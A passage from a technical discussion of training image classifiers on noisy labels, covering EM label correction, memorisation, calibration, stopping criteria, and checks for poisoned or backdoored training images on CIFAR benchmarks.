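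At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction is only 0.4 points more accurate than plain cross-entropy. Neither network can have memorised all the noisy labels, because a network that had would in theory be about 20% accurate. Feng and colleagues don't state which transition matrix $T$ they used for these forward-correction scores, so their 800-epoch runs are a better test of forward correction with a perfect matrix.

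DivideMix does best in eight of the ten rows, several by a wide margin, and the frozen version wins only at 90% noise, so Feng and colleagues are generous in calling their remedies fully competitive with sample selection. However, DivideMix also uses two networks and semi-supervised learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between correcting labels and selecting them.

The table also doesn't show how much the correction helps. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup alone scores the same as mixup with pretraining and correction. A run with pretrained features and mixup but no $T$ would isolate the correction's effect.

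### What each remedy constrains

**Freezing the features** leaves only a linear layer to train. With 512 features and ten classes, the layer has about 5,000 parameters, too few to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels. So the frozen version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops only from 88.1% to 82.5% as symmetric noise rises from 20% to 90%.

Freezing the features also helps with convergence, because the classifier's M-step becomes a logistic regression with soft targets. With a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), this regression has a single best solution, which is the main condition in Vaida's proof of convergence. The parameters may still converge to a poor stationary point. The classifier also can't improve on its frozen features, and in three rows of the table the frozen version does worse than plain cross-entropy.

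**Pretraining without freezing** changes the starting point, but the network can still end up memorising the corrupted labels. At 90% noise on CIFAR-100, training the full network lowers accuracy to 16.2%, compared with 44.1% for frozen features. Sabolić and colleagues also train the full network, for about 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, and their pseudo-labels stay accurate. But they usually poison only a tenth of the data, and they stop long before the 800 epochs that Feng and colleagues used to observe the collapse.

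**Warm-up and early stopping** limit how long the classifier has to memorise individual labels. A warm-up trains it briefly before the first E-step so that it learns some shared patterns. If the warm-up runs too long, the classifier also memorises labels, and the first posteriors reflect them. Early stopping keeps the model saved near peak accuracy, so it needs some way to detect that peak.

Mixup constrains the network's predictions between training images. If the network memorises a wrong label by changing its prediction sharply around one image, its loss rises when training blends that image with another. This makes memorisation harder but not impossible, and accuracy with mixup alone still falls to 52.2% on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise.

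Running the E-step less often slows the feedback from the network's own mistakes but can't stop it. This helps most when something else already prevents the network from fitting each image exactly.

**Several labels per image** reduce the errors that a network can memorise. With one label per image at 80% accuracy, a network that memorises the labels is wrong on a fifth of the images. With ten independent, equally accurate labels per image, the memorised labels favour the wrong class on only 0.6% of images and are tied on another 2.6%.

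Feng and colleagues tested this by running correction with the true $T$ and comparing it with selection based on perfect knowledge of which labels are correct. Correction became steadily more accurate as the number of labels per image rose from one to ten, until it came close to ideal selection. They attribute the difficulty with single labels to lost information. Under 80% symmetric noise with ten equally common classes, one recorded label carries about 0.06 bits of information about the true class, compared with 3.3 bits for a clean label.

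### Overconfidence corrupts the posterior

The E-step treats the classifier's output as a real probability, so it matters whether the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the correct odds for an image are 3 to 1 for "cat", and its label, "dog", favours dog by 4 to 1. The posterior for cat should be 0.43. If the classifier's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, its odds become 9 to 1 and the posterior becomes 0.69. The E-step then overrules a label it should have kept, even though the classifier's most probable class is cat in both cases.

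Memorisation causes the opposite mistake. If the network has learned the wrong label, "dog", and gives it a probability of 99%, the E-step multiplies the odds of 99 to 1 by four. This counts the label twice, because the classifier's confidence already came from it.

Feng and colleagues measure calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They prove that forward correction brings this gap to zero given unlimited data and the true $T$, while uncorrected training does not. Once a model has memorised the corrupted labels, every prediction has a confidence of 1, so the gap equals the error rate. On frozen features, the correction improved calibration more consistently than accuracy. This is a good reason to use it even where accuracy barely changes, because an E-step uses the predicted probabilities and not just the top class.

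A common way to correct a classifier's confidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides all its scores by one constant. Without clean labels, one can pass the predictions through $T$ and choose the constant that makes the held-out recorded labels most probable. This depends on $T$ being right, and if $T$ overstates the noise, the fitted constant will make the classifier too confident.

A more thorough fix is to split the data into parts and compute each image's $p(l|x)$ with a network that never trained on that image. In the cat example, $p$ would stay at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.69, because the label would count only once. This requires several training runs. It also can't remove a backdoor, because images in the other parts contain the same trigger.

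### Checks without clean labels

A rough estimate of the noise rate is enough to test for memorisation. A perfect classifier agrees with the recorded labels only as often as they are correct. If 80% of the labels are wrong and the network agrees with half of its training labels, it must have learned the wrong label for at least 30% of the images.

The posteriors allow a similar test. The probability that $q$ gives to classes other than the recorded one, averaged over the training set, should be close to the noise rate. If that average falls steadily towards zero, the network is memorising the corrupted labels. When EM also learns $T$, the diagonal of $T$ will drift towards one at the same time.

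To decide when to stop training, one can pass the model's predictions on held-out examples through $T$ and compute the likelihood of their recorded labels. Training stops when this likelihood starts to fall. It is also a better score than the training likelihood for choosing among several starting points. But the differences can be small. At 80% symmetric noise with ten classes, an improvement in true accuracy from 63% to 85% raises agreement with held-out labels only from about 15.9% to 18.3%, so a few hundred examples won't be enough to detect it.

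This test can mislead under a backdoor attack because the held-out labels contain the same poison. If an attacker poisons a tenth of the data, a network that has learned the trigger will match nearly all of the poisoned held-out labels and can score almost ten points higher than one that ignores the trigger. Choosing the model by this score would then favour the backdoored network.

You can also plant errors by changing 500 labels at random, keeping a list of the originals, and tracking how often $q$ restores them during training. A recovery rate that rises and then falls is a direct sign of memorisation. To imitate a backdoor, you can add a small pattern to some images, relabel them, and test whether the pattern controls the trained classifier's predictions. Passing either test is only modest reassurance, because real mistakes fall on ambiguous images and a real attacker will choose a better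 trigger.

### Checks with a small clean set

Relabelling some of the training images is more useful than collecting new ones, because it gives a clean label, a recorded label and a posterior for the same picture. A random sample allows three measurements:

- **The matrix.** With 100 images that really show cats, an error rate of 20% comes out with a standard error of four points. That is enough to expose a badly wrong $T$, but not to estimate rare errors.
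- **The posteriors.** Among images whose top class has a $q$ of about 0.85, roughly 85% should belong to that class. A much lower share means that the soft labels are overconfident.
- **The stopping point.** At 85% accuracy, 1,000 clean images give a standard error of about one point. They will reveal a collapse like the one that Feng and colleagues observed, but may not separate two neighbouring checkpoints. These images should stay out of training, or the network may memorise their recorded labels.

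For a suspected backdoor, a random sample may contain few poisoned images, and high accuracy on images without the trigger doesn't show whether there is a backdoor. It is better to check the labels of images where $q$ disagrees with the recorded label. But if the attack has already succeeded, $q$ will agree with the attacker's labels, and this check will miss the poisoned images. A second check should therefore use features learned without labels to find images whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different recorded label.
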